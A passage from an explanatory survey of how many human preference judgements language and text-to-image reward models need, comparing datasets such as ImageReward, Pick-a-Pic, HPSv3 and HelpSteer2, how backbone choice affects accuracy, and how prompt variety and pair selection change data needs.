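| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 73.5 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The model trained on the votes and then on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs did better on all eight tests with verifiable answers than the model trained on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without the votes. But it beat the model trained on 800,000 pairs without the votes on only one of the eight. A good starting point can therefore replace a lot of preference data, though not all of it. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in who labelled them (a language model labelled UltraFeedback), so size alone doesn't explain the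 differences between rows. This is clearest in the harmlessness column, where the largest dataset gives the worst result.

Broad coverage still takes a lot of data because some requests are rare. In the collection behind *Skywork-Reward-V2*, information seeking and coding make up over 70% of the prompts and brainstorming only 0.16%. At that share, a set of 7,000 pairs would contain about 11 brainstorming prompts, and a set of 26 million about 42,000. Judging brainstorming badly would barely lower a reward model's average accuracy, but people who used the chatbot for brainstorming would notice. Developers can reduce the total by collecting more of the rare prompts, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues did when they searched for pairs like those their model got wrong. This only works if they know which kinds of prompt are missing or have test data that shows it.

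The table below lists the main datasets. The accuracies come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Study | Task | Backbone | Judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-3 style, 160 million to 13 billion parameters | 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons by hired raters | About 1.1 points more per doubling of data; 66.5% on news summaries |
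| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Helpful and harmless conversation | 13 million to 52 billion parameters | About 86,000 comparisons by crowdworkers | Rises roughly with the logarithm of the data |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | General instructions | GPT-3, 6 billion parameters | Rankings by contractors for about 33,000 prompts | 69.6% on the choices of new raters |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | General chat | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | About 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators | 93.9% on RewardBench |
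| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Forum answers, then general chat | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 15 million pairs from forum votes, then about 7,000 from HelpSteer2 | 66.7% on chatbot users' choices |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | General chat, code and mathematics | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 26 million pairs, at most about 4% with human labels | 85.8% on average over seven benchmarks |
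| Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026 | General chat and science | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1,000 to 12,000 pairs with machine-written rubrics | 85.6% to 86.0% on average over three benchmarks |

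## How much data have image reward models needed?

Early image reward models learned to check colours and counts from about 23,000 binary labels, or to judge pictures in general from about 130,000 comparisons. By 2025 a general-purpose model used about 1.5 million comparisons. The extra data helped a lot on images unlike those in the older datasets, but added only one to three percentage points on the older test sets.

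### Colours, counts and backgrounds

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to judge only whether an image matches its prompt. They wrote 2,774 prompts, such as "two blue dogs in the forest", by combining 25 objects with nine colours, the numbers one to six and eight backgrounds. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 6 or 60 images per prompt, 27,528 in all. Two people marked the images good or bad, viewing three for the same prompt at a time. They skipped 5% because the answer was unclear. About 70% of the images for colour prompts were marked good, compared with 34% for prompts that specified a number of objects.

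Lee and colleagues built their reward model on CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. They kept CLIP frozen and passed its image and prompt features to a small network with two hidden layers, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. They trained the small network on about 23,000 of the labels, with a squared-error loss and targets of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones.

They also found a way to get more out of each label. If a person has marked an image as good for "a red dog", it is almost certainly wrong for "a green dog". For every good image, a simple program wrote altered prompts with other colours, numbers or backgrounds, and the reward model had to pick the original prompt from the list. It scores the image x against each prompt z, and the probability it gives to prompt i is

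P(i) = exp(r(x, zᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, zⱼ)/T)

where T is a constant, set to 2. Training added half of the loss from this task to the squared error. The extra task raised accuracy on both familiar and new prompts, without any new human labels.

The researchers trained the reward model on binary labels but tested it on comparisons. On prompts about bears, tigers, rabbits, roses and wolves, which they had kept out of the training labels, it picked the image that people preferred about 80% of the time. CLIP's similarity score between image and prompt was less accurate. When the researchers halved the number of images per prompt, accuracy fell on both familiar and new prompts, so even this narrow task benefited from more than about 12,000 labels. They kept the same prompts, so we can't tell whether halving the number of prompts would have reduced accuracy more. They did not vary the backbone or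 the type of label.

The small network could learn from only 23,000 labels because the vocabulary has just 48 entries and CLIP had already learned most of them from captions, which left few features to weigh. A property like beauty is harder to learn, partly because altering the prompts doesn't work for it. Changing "red" to "green" creates a wrong match, but no change to the prompt reveals which of two correct images of a red dog people find more attractive.

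### ImageReward and its first thousand prompts

Xu and colleagues wanted ImageReward to judge images of whatever users ask for, so they took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million user prompts, many of them similar. To avoid paying for near-duplicates, they used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were, split the collection into 100 groups and picked 100 prompts from each, favouring those that resembled many prompts not yet picked. Prompts about people or art still made up about two-thirds of the final set.

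Applicants for the annotation work first took a test, and the researchers turned away those who agreed too little with them or with the annotators as a group. Only one person ranked the images for each prompt. The guidelines also set rules for common conflicts. A realistic and harmless image usually ranks above one that follows the prompt more closely, and the more toxic of two images ranks lower even if it fits the prompt better. Such rules make annotators more consistent, but the reward model learns the rules along with the annotators' own taste.

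The researchers then trained ImageReward on different amounts of this data. They don't give a unit for the sizes, but it must be prompts, because they say elsewhere that the full training set has about 8,000 prompts. The table shows preference accuracy in percent and my estimate of the number of comparisons, at about 15.5 per prompt.

| Training prompts | Comparisons, roughly | BLIP backbone | CLIP backbone |
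|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 63.07 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 31,000 | 63.18 | not tested |
| 4,000 | 62,000 | 64.71 | 61.87 |
| 8,000 | 130,000 | 65.14 | 62.98 |

BLIP can also score images without preference data, by computing how similar an image is to the prompt. This picks the preferred image 57.76% of the time. The full training set adds 7.4 points to that baseline, and the first eighth of it provides 5.3 of them, or 72%. Measured from random guessing, the first eighth's share is 86%. The 72% is approximate because ImageReward's network differs somewhat from the one behind this similarity score.

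After the first thousand prompts, each doubling of the data added 0.7 points on average. The gains were very uneven (0.1, 1.5 and 0.4 points), which could well be chance in a test with 466 prompts. Xu and colleagues concluded that more annotation would improve the model. That is probably right, but at this rate another two points would take about 64,000 prompts, or a million comparisons.

The backbone mattered more than the amount of data. A reward model built on BLIP reached the same accuracy with 1,000 prompts as one built on CLIP did with 8,000. The researchers suggest that BLIP benefits from cleaner pretraining data, and note that it processes the prompt and image together, whereas CLIP encodes them separately.

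ImageReward learned quickly from its 130,000 comparisons and then overfitted, which the researchers fixed by freezing 70% of the backbone's transformer layers. They also had to search carefully for the right learning rate and batch size, so another team with the same data could easily end up with a worse model.

The test set is also less noisy than the training set, because Xu and colleagues took its prompts from annotators who agreed more often with the researchers. Accuracy would probably be lower for an average annotator. Still, an accuracy of 65% is close to what one can expect, since two annotators agreed on only about 65% of pairs.

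### Half a million choices by users

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices from the people who wrote the prompts rather than from hired raters. They built a free web app that shows two images for a user's prompt. The user picks one or declares a tie, and the app replaces the rejected image with a new one until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, people used the app more and raters agreed more often with this format than when the app showed four images or didn't allow ties.

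The training set had 583,747 comparisons from 37,523 prompts and 4,375 users. That is about 16 comparisons per prompt, nearly the same as for ImageReward. Consecutive comparisons often share an image because the winner stays on the screen. Since a few prompts had very many comparisons, Kirstain and colleagues gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt occurred.

The resulting reward model, PickScore, is a version of CLIP with the same architecture. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. It ran for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each, or 512,000 comparisons in total, which is less than one pass through the dataset. The researchers then kept the version that did best on validation data, which may have been trained on fewer comparisons. They did not train on smaller subsets, so we don't know how much accuracy would have dropped with, for example, 50,000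 comparisons.

PickScore reached 70.5%, compared with 60.8% for CLIP without preference training and 68.0% for human experts. The scoring rule gives half a point when either the user's judgment or the model's prediction is a tie, but not both. Random scores reach 56.8% under this rule, so these figures are not directly comparable with ImageReward's 65.1%. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind, which made the task harder. The test set had only 500 comparisons, so the 2.5-point gap between PickScore and the experts could be due to chance.

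The researchers also tried to get more training signal from the same data by having the model tell the preferred image apart from the images for all other prompts in the batch, as well as from the rejected one. Accuracy dropped to 65.2%. Contrasts with wrong prompts helped Lee and colleagues because matching the prompt was their whole task. Pick-a-Pic users mostly choose between two images made for the same prompt, so learning to distinguish images of different things, such as a panda and a sneaker, probably teaches a model little about those choices.

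The collection kept growing, and *FestDPO* (2026) gives the size of its second version as 851,293 comparisons from 58,960 prompts.

### Picking one image out of 64

Xu and colleagues also had three reward models each pick the best of 64 images, and raters compared the picks with an ordinary image from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the reward models was HPS, a CLIP model from 2023 trained on about 25,000 choices in which users of a chat server picked the best of a few images.

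| Reward model | Training judgements | Accuracy on ImageReward's test set | Wins of its picks, real user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | About 25,000 picks | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| PickScore | 583,747 comparisons | 62.8% | 72.2% |
| ImageReward | About 130,000 comparisons | 65.1% | 73.3% |

Choosing at random would give about 50% in the last column. HPS therefore got roughly three-quarters of the gain over chance with a small fraction of the judgements. ImageReward did slightly better than PickScore with less than a quarter as many comparisons, but ImageReward's own developers ran this test, with prompts from the same collection as its training data. The models also have different backbones, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

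Kirstain and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 images per prompt. Experts preferred PickScore's choice to that of untrained CLIP 71.3% of the time, and to that of a predictor of general attractiveness 85.1% of the time. Even choosing 4 of 16 images with Lee and colleagues' much narrower model made a clear difference. In 46% of test cases, at least seven of nine raters found that the selected images matched the prompt better than randomly chosen ones.

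### Nearly a million pairs, rated on four aspects

HPS v2, the successor to HPS, had about 798,000 choices over roughly 434,000 images. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 918,315 pairs made from 607,541 images by nine generators. The researchers had about 52,000 prompts left after removing garbled ones, and used GPT-4 to write about 14,000 more for subjects that were rare.

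Three people rated each of the 918,315 pairs on aesthetics, details, match with the prompt and overall quality, which makes about 2.75 million completed rating forms. The team had 170 raters and 28 inspectors, who checked a fifth of the work. Rating the pairs this way took far more effort than collecting one click per pair.

The resulting model, MPS, reached 74.2% accuracy on overall quality. Zhang and colleagues also trained PickScore's architecture on their own data. The published PickScore was right 69.5% of the time on their test set, and the retrained version 70.7%, so almost 900,000 new pairs from the same source as the test set added only about one point. Adding a layer that relates each part of the image to the words of the prompt raised accuracy to 74.1%. This change in architecture gained about three times as much as the new data and required no extra human labeling.

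Some aspects also needed much more data than others. The table compares MPS with CLIP's similarity score, which uses no preference data, and PickScore, which was trained on overall choices.

| Aspect | CLIP similarity | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 63.7% | 69.5% | 74.2% |
| Aesthetics | 68.1% | 71.0% | 83.9% |
| Match with the prompt | 82.7% | 70.9% | 83.9% |
| Details | 61.7% | 56.7% | 85.2% |

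At judging which image better matched the prompt, the pretrained backbone was already nearly as accurate as a model trained on 900,000 pairs. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues, whose model clearly beat CLIP on the same kind of question. But they deliberately chose prompts that tested things generators often get wrong, such as counts, and CLIP may be weak on these too. In the larger dataset, four-fifths of the pairs compared images from two different generators, and such images may differ more obviously.

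By contrast, CLIP's similarity score is a poor measure of details such as distorted hands or blurred textures. Training PickScore on hundreds of thousands of overall choices between images didn't teach it to recognise these flaws either, but training on answers to direct questions about details did work. This is probably partly because choosing the more beautiful image doesn't show whether the rater noticed its extra finger.

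Asking about several aspects also made each pair more useful, evidently because judgements on one aspect helped the model with the others. When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model with the same architecture for each aspect, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 76.8% on details and from 74.2% to 73.5% on overall quality. They varied the architecture and the aspects used in training, but not the number of pairs.

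### The same network on four datasets

It is unclear whether differences between published models come from the data or the backbone. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) makes the two easier to separate by training one network on several datasets and several networks on one dataset.

Their own training set has about 1.5 million pairs. One part, with 652,000 pairs, is mostly new and includes images from recent generators and real photographs. The researchers added 250,000 pairs filtered from HPS v2, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 120,000 from ImageReward and 150,000 choices by users of the image service Midjourney. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair, and the researchers kept only pairs with a confidence above 95%. To qualify, raters had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

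The new pairs alone may therefore represent some six million choices, not counting those for pairs the researchers threw out. But each choice is quick. Raters took about six seconds on average in one example that Ma and colleagues give, and about ten in another.

The network was Qwen2-VL, a vision–language model with 7 billion parameters. This is its accuracy in percent on four test sets, depending on the training data:

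| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPS v2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| The full mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Each of the three older datasets gave the best result of the three on its own test set, but their size made little difference on the other test sets. ImageReward's data has far fewer comparisons than the others, yet it worked as well as HPS v2 on the Pick-a-Pic test and slightly better than Pick-a-Pic on the HPS v2 test. A developer whose users are unlike any of these raters therefore can't expect much benefit from choosing the largest dataset.

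The table also shows little benefit from a stronger backbone. On ImageReward's data, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.5%, while the much smaller BLIP had reached 65.1% two years earlier. On Pick-a-Pic it reached 70.6%, compared with PickScore's 70.5%, although the two results may not treat ties in the same way. On HPS v2 it scored one point below the original CLIP model. Training on the full mixture added only 1.3 to 3.1 points on these tests. Since neither a stronger backbone nor several times the data made much difference, these models are probably already close to a limit set by disagreement between raters.

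The HPSv3 test is different because it includes newer generators and its pairs have clear winners. On this test, the full mixture beat the best older dataset by ten points, but this gain also required the large backbone. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the full mixture, it reached only 63.5%, about the same as the large model trained on ImageReward's data alone. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. Language models showed a similar pattern with forum votes, where only the largest backbone improved on all the tests with verifiable answers.

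The size of the backbone effect is less certain than these figures suggest, because the researchers used the same training settings for every network, and those settings may have suited the large model best. The 2-billion-parameter model did worse than CLIP on three of the four tests in their comparison. On ImageReward's test, for instance, it scored 57.9% against CLIP's 62.4%.

Changing the loss also helped a little. The network predicts a mean and a spread for each image instead of one number, so it can represent uncertainty when an image's labels conflict. This raised accuracy over the usual loss by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic and by less than one point on the other tests. Ma and colleagues varied the backbone, the loss and the source of the data, but they did not train on different amounts of data from the same source. ImageReward's four training set sizes, the largest of which is 130,000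 comparisons, therefore remain the clearest evidence here of how accuracy grows with the number of judgements.

Ranking whole generators takes less precision than ranking single images, because errors partly cancel out over many prompts. Ma and colleagues compared each reward model's ranking of a range of generators with people's ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPS v2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward, but only 0.30 for CLIP without preference training. A reward model trained on about a hundred thousand comparisons may therefore be enough to tell which of two generators is better on average, unless the two are close.

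The table below lists the main datasets in the same form as for language. Again, the accuracies come from different tests.

| Study | Task | Backbone | Judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | Match with prompts about count, colour and background | CLIP, frozen | About 23,000 binary labels by two people | About 80% on new objects |
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | General user prompts | BLIP, 70% of layers frozen | Rankings for 1,000 to 8,000 prompts, or about 16,000 to 130,000 comparisons | 63.1% to 65.1% |
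| Kirstain and colleagues, 2023 | General user prompts | CLIP | 583,747 comparisons by app users | 70.5%, where random scores reach 56.8% |
| HPS v2, 2023 | General prompts and photo captions | CLIP | About 798,000 choices by hired raters | 83.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Four aspects of general images | CLIP with an added layer | 898,315 training pairs, three raters each | 74.2% on overall quality |
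| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | General images, including photographs | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | About 1.5 million pairs from several sources | 76.9% |

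## How do the breadth of the task and the diversity of candidates change the number?

The narrowest image dataset discussed so far covered colours, counts and backgrounds with about 23,000 binary labels. A reward model that only has to detect one defect in one generator's images can be trained with a hundred labels. The number needed grows with the variety of requests and outputs the model has to judge, but variety in the training data also makes the model's scores more reliable on requests that nobody labelled.

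### One defect at a time

*Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models to keep a single unwanted feature out of generated images. The generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. A person clicked on the bad images in a sample, and a small network learned from these binary labels to estimate the probability that an image is good. During generation, the researchers nudged each step in the direction that raised this probability, without changing the generator's weights.

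The easiest task was to stop a generator of handwritten sevens from drawing a stroke across the digit. In the hardest, the generator produced bedrooms, and the bad ones looked broken, for example because the bed was misshapen or the walls were bent. A third task used Stable Diffusion with the prompt "A photo of a human", which sometimes gave a picture with text across it, or only text. The table shows the percentage of bad images before and after:

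| Defect | Human labels | Before | One reward model | Five combined | Five, with extra guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | About 100 | 11.9 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Watermarks on churches | About 3 minutes' work | 11.4 | 3.02 | 1.36 | 0.76 |
| Stray text | About 600 | 23.7 | 7.10 | 3.86 | 1.24 |
| Broken bedrooms | About 900 | 12.6 | 8.68 | 4.56 | 1.36 |

Most of the labelling went into finding bad examples. Because 12.6% of the bedroom images were broken, a person has to look at about 800 to find the 100 broken ones needed to train the reward model. The good images found along the way are much less useful. A single reward model trained on 30 watermarked and 30 clean church images left fewer watermarks (3.0%) than one trained on the same 30 watermarked images and 150 clean ones (3.8%). The result for stray text was similar, but the extra good images helped slightly for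 sevens and bedrooms.

To use the surplus of good images, Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models, each on all the bad images and its own random sample of equally many good ones. They then multiplied the five scores, so a low score from any one model makes the combined score low. This roughly halved the share of bad images compared with a single model, without any new labels.

Pretraining also kept the numbers low. For churches, stray text and bedrooms, the researchers started from ResNet18, a network already trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. They replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network, a step they call essential for these tasks. For the sevens they could start from random weights, presumably because those images differ mainly in the shape of one digit.

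The last column includes extra guidance steps, which strengthen the nudges during generation. These steps also need no labels, so the best percentages reflect both the reward model and the guidance method. Without them, the share of broken bedrooms was still more than a third of its original level.

Another experiment shows the value of labelling in rounds. A generator trained on photographs of tench, a kind of fish, showed a human face in 68.6% of its images, because anglers often pose with their catch. Yoon and colleagues labelled ten images with faces and ten without, trained a reward model on them, and used it to guide the generator. In each of two further rounds, they labelled 20 of the new images and retrained the reward model on all the labels so far. The share of images with faces fell to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. When all the labelled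 images came from the original generator instead, the share was 10.7% with 40 labels and 6.8% with 60. Labelling in rounds worked better because the later images included the kinds of faces that the earlier reward model had missed.

These totals count only the images used for training, though. By the third round only 7.5% of images had a face, so finding ten more meant looking at about 130. For a defect that is rare from the start, Yoon and colleagues consider a second round too much labeling, since finding ten bad images might take about a thousand labels.

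Conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers labelled the images themselves, using criteria that left little room for disagreement. For bedrooms, they listed seven kinds of damage and several oddities to ignore, such as complicated wallpaper. Training took tens or hundreds of labels, but evaluation took thousands. A developer can't avoid labelling a large evaluation set, because if 1% of images are bad, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

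### What 5,000 and 60,000 judgements taught a language model

Language has a similar contrast between an easy and a harder task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, for both. In the easy task, the model continued a book excerpt, and raters favoured either happy or vividly descriptive text. In the harder one, it summarised Reddit posts and news articles. In both tasks, raters picked the best of four candidates, so each choice yields three comparisons.

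About 5,000 such choices were enough for style. Raters preferred the tuned generator's text to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. A generator tuned with 20,000 choices beat the 5,000-choice one only 52% and 53% of the time, but using fewer than 5,000 made the results worse. The reward model had to learn to recognize the mood of a sentence or so, and the researchers point to earlier work in which language models learned to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

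In a simulation, the same team replaced the raters with a sentiment classifier. A smaller GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as when it trained directly on the classifier's scores. The number needed therefore depends heavily on the standard of success, since 5,000 choices can produce an improvement that people clearly notice while leaving out much of the detail in the reward.

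For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 choices, and the generator learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit posts and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Copying is safe because a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and some raters may have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

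The researchers could not show that their reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying. The generator skipped openings such as "hello", but it had done that before training too. More data did not steadily improve the results either. The generator trained with 60,000 choices beat the one trained with 15,000 on Reddit posts but not on news, and beat the one trained with 30,000 on news but not on Reddit posts.

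The larger number for summaries therefore doesn't measure how many judgements the task requires. In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues used a similar number of judgements, with larger models and closer supervision of the raters, and their reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human. A hard task takes more judgements than an easy one, but it also gives raters more opportunity to rely on a shortcut, which the reward model will then learn.

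Collecting new labels during training helped with summaries, as it had with faces. Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the original generator's outputs with one that they kept retraining on new outputs. Both methods used 60,000 choices, and raters preferred the summaries from the second about 65% of the time. Retraining made no clear difference for style.

### More prompts or more candidates per prompt

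A developer who can afford a fixed number of judgements can spread them over many prompts or concentrate them on a few. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does RLHF Scale?* with 11,000 mathematics questions. One series used all the questions and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40, and the other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the share of questions used from one-eighth to all. Five solutions to each of 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions both give 55,000 training examples.

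At equal size, the reward models trained on more questions consistently chose better solutions, and their advantage was larger when they chose from 64 solutions than from 4. With 40 solutions per question, adding questions improved results almost linearly. The labels only marked whether a solution was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether human preference data would give the same result. The reason for the result probably applies to preferences too, since a second judgement on the same prompt partly repeats the first.

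Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap. If judgements on the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n judgements with m per prompt are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, 55,000 judgements are worth about 31,000 at five per prompt, but only about 6,000 at forty.

Even so, one judgement per prompt isn't always the best choice, because a rater has to read the prompt before judging anything. Ziegler and colleagues showed four candidates at a time for this reason. If reading the prompt takes time a and each judgement takes time b, the most efficient number of judgements per prompt is

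√[(a/b) · (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose a rater needs 60 seconds to read an article and 15 seconds to judge each summary. With ρ = 0.2, the best number of judgements per article is four. For an image prompt that takes two seconds to read and six seconds per judgement, the best number is about one. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide to training a network, but it suggests that image datasets should cover more prompts with fewer judgements on each than datasets about long texts.

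The early image datasets ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic both have about 16 comparisons per prompt. By contrast, the dataset behind *HPSv3++* (2026), a successor to HPSv3, has 212,000 pairs from 185,000 prompts, or little more than one pair per prompt. *HPSv3++* reports 86.7% accuracy on HPSv3's test set, about ten points above HPSv3. But its reward model also accounts for how capable the generator is, so the wider range of prompts may not explain the gain.

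The balance can be different for test data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses simulated comparisons to examine how well accuracy on a test set predicts the outcome of optimisation. At a fixed number of comparisons, more candidates per prompt improved the prediction for best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded when that number was small. The improvement makes sense because best-of-n requires the model to order many candidates for the same prompt. More candidates brought no significant advantage for reinforcement learning.

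### How different the candidates should be

Two candidates for one prompt can be almost identical or can differ in every respect. Similar ones are harder to judge. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated the effect for candidates whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A rater picks the better of two with a probability that grows with the difference in reward, multiplied by the rater's skill β:

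| β²σ² | Share of pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

Label quality depends only on the product of the candidates' spread and the raters' skill, so doubling either improves the labels equally. Increasing the spread is usually easier, because a developer can raise the generator's randomness or add a second generator.

Sun and colleagues also propose comparing outputs for different prompts. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, such pairs differ more in reward on average and so get at least as many correct labels. But those labels may not be useful. If most of the difference comes from one prompt being easier than the other, the reward model learns which prompts are easy, which doesn't help it choose between candidates for the same prompt. People may also find it odd to compare outputs for unrelated prompts, such as a recipe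 and a tax calculation.

A label can be correct and still provide almost no information, as when one of the two images is pure noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison provides the most information about the weight of a single feature when the better candidate wins about 92% of the time. A pair that splits raters 60 to 40 provides about one-eleventh as much, and a pair on which the better candidate wins 99.75% of the time provides about one-fifth as much. The best pairs therefore have a fairly clear but not obvious winner, at least for learning one weight.

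Experiments suggest that a strong backbone reduces the need to select pairs of dissimilar answers. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, used another language model to measure the similarity of the two answers in each pair. They trained reward models on dissimilar pairs and on random samples of the same size. Dissimilar pairs often improved the accuracy of a backbone with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to backbones with a billion or more. A larger backbone can probably represent small differences between similar answers that a smaller one may miss.

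Some researchers deliberately make candidates similar. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (2024) describes a design in which the answers to a prompt form a tree, so two answers may be identical up to the third sentence and then split. A comparison between them depends only on the text after the split, which could make it easier to learn which part of an answer the rater cared about.

For images, a pair can also differ in its prompts. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) adds pairs that show the same image with two prompts, only one of which fits. These pairs come from existing visual reasoning datasets, so they need no new human preferences. Training on preferences alone had weakened the backbone's ability to count objects and to tell which object has which property. Training on both kinds of pairs improved this ability and preference accuracy. On prompts that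 specify several objects and their properties, the model also improved generated images more than HPSv3 did, although HPSv3 was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

A wrong prompt is useful if it differs from the right one in a single detail that the model would otherwise overlook. Lee and colleagues created such prompts by altering colours and numbers, whereas Kirstain and colleagues tried unrelated prompts.

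### When the generator changes

A reward model trained on one generator's outputs will often have to judge another's, since developers replace image generators and chatbots every few months. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions from GLM models and used them to select solutions written by another company's Llama 3. In mathematics, the reward models still picked better solutions when they had more to choose from. On a science test and a programming test, more options sometimes led to worse picks, but this also happened with the GLM solutions.

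The type of label also affected transfer. Some of the reward models were trained on labels for each step of a solution, and others only on labels for the final result. The models trained on step labels generally did better on Llama's mathematical solutions. They were less reliable on subjects that had no step labels in their training data, and one almost failed on the scientific questions. Step labels seem to help more with a new generator than with a new subject.

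A change of generator matters less in mathematics than in matters of taste, because a correct answer is correct whichever model writes it. New image generators produce new styles and new mistakes, which may explain much of the ten-point advantage that HPSv3's mixture had over the older datasets on recent images, although the mixture was also larger. Even a dataset of half a million comparisons can lose much of its value when its images go out of date.

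One response is to keep collecting preferences on whatever generators people are using. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on votes from the Arena Leaderboard, a website where users compare generators. After the researchers removed careless voters and poor prompts, about 5 million pairs remained, covering more than 100 generators and collected over nearly 14 months. If the votes were evenly spread, each generator would appear in up to 100,000 pairs.

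Mixing so many generators gives the reward model a new shortcut. If images from one generator nearly always beat those from another, the model can predict the votes by recognising the generator, perhaps from its typical contrast or colours. It would then be poor at judging which of two images from the same generator is better, which is what best-of-n requires. The researchers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images and added noise to make the model rely less on these properties. This probably weakens the shortcut, but a generator's typical composition survives these changes. Training on pairs from a single generator is a more direct remedy, because recognising the generator doesn't help predict which image won.

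Even with 5 million votes, the researchers' model scores general visual quality but doesn't specifically measure whether the image follows the prompt, so they added separate scores for missing content and for unwanted additions.

### Why variety costs data and also saves it

The theory for frozen features explains both effects. Suppose 20 features, such as accuracy, matter for every kind of request, and each kind has ten more of its own. A reward model for one kind has 30 weights to learn, and one for ten kinds has 120. Standard theory gives about 100 comparisons per feature for an error of 0.2, so the first model needs about 3,000 comparisons and the second about 12,000. The broad dataset therefore needs four times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy on its own test set.

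Ten separate reward models would need 30,000 comparisons in total, because each would have to learn the 20 shared weights again. If a developer collects data for only one kind and then uses the model for all ten, 90 of the 120 weights remain unknown however large the dataset is, which is the coverage problem from the error bound.

Variety also helps separate features that usually occur together. Most of the accurate summaries that Ziegler and colleagues collected were copied, so it was hard to tell from the data whether raters wanted accuracy or copying. Comparisons from a task where copying is useless, such as answering a question about the article in one's own words, would have separated the two.

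Results from Shen and colleagues fit this account. The researchers trained reward models on different amounts of data from four public collections of conversations. Within a collection, doubling the data improved accuracy on held-out pairs, with the largest gains, 2.4% to 4.7%, on the safety collection PKU-SafeRLHF. Larger backbones gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, which covers tasks outside each collection, more data often didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one case, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

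At every dataset size, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF for safety. Adding more comparisons of a kind that is already plentiful mostly refines weights the model has already learned. A developer who plans to use the model on unfamiliar requests therefore gains more from a new source of prompts than from doubling an old one.

### Choosing which pairs to label

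Generating candidates is much cheaper than having people judge them, so a developer can generate far more pairs than raters have time for and select the most useful ones for them to judge. This is called active learning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues did something similar when they looked for pairs like those their language reward model got wrong.

The simplest rule is to select pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal scores. Raters may be split on many of these pairs too, in which case a label provides little information. A better rule is to select, from these pairs, those whose candidates differ in a feature whose weight is still poorly known. A label will help there, but not where the weights are well known and the candidates really are about equally good.

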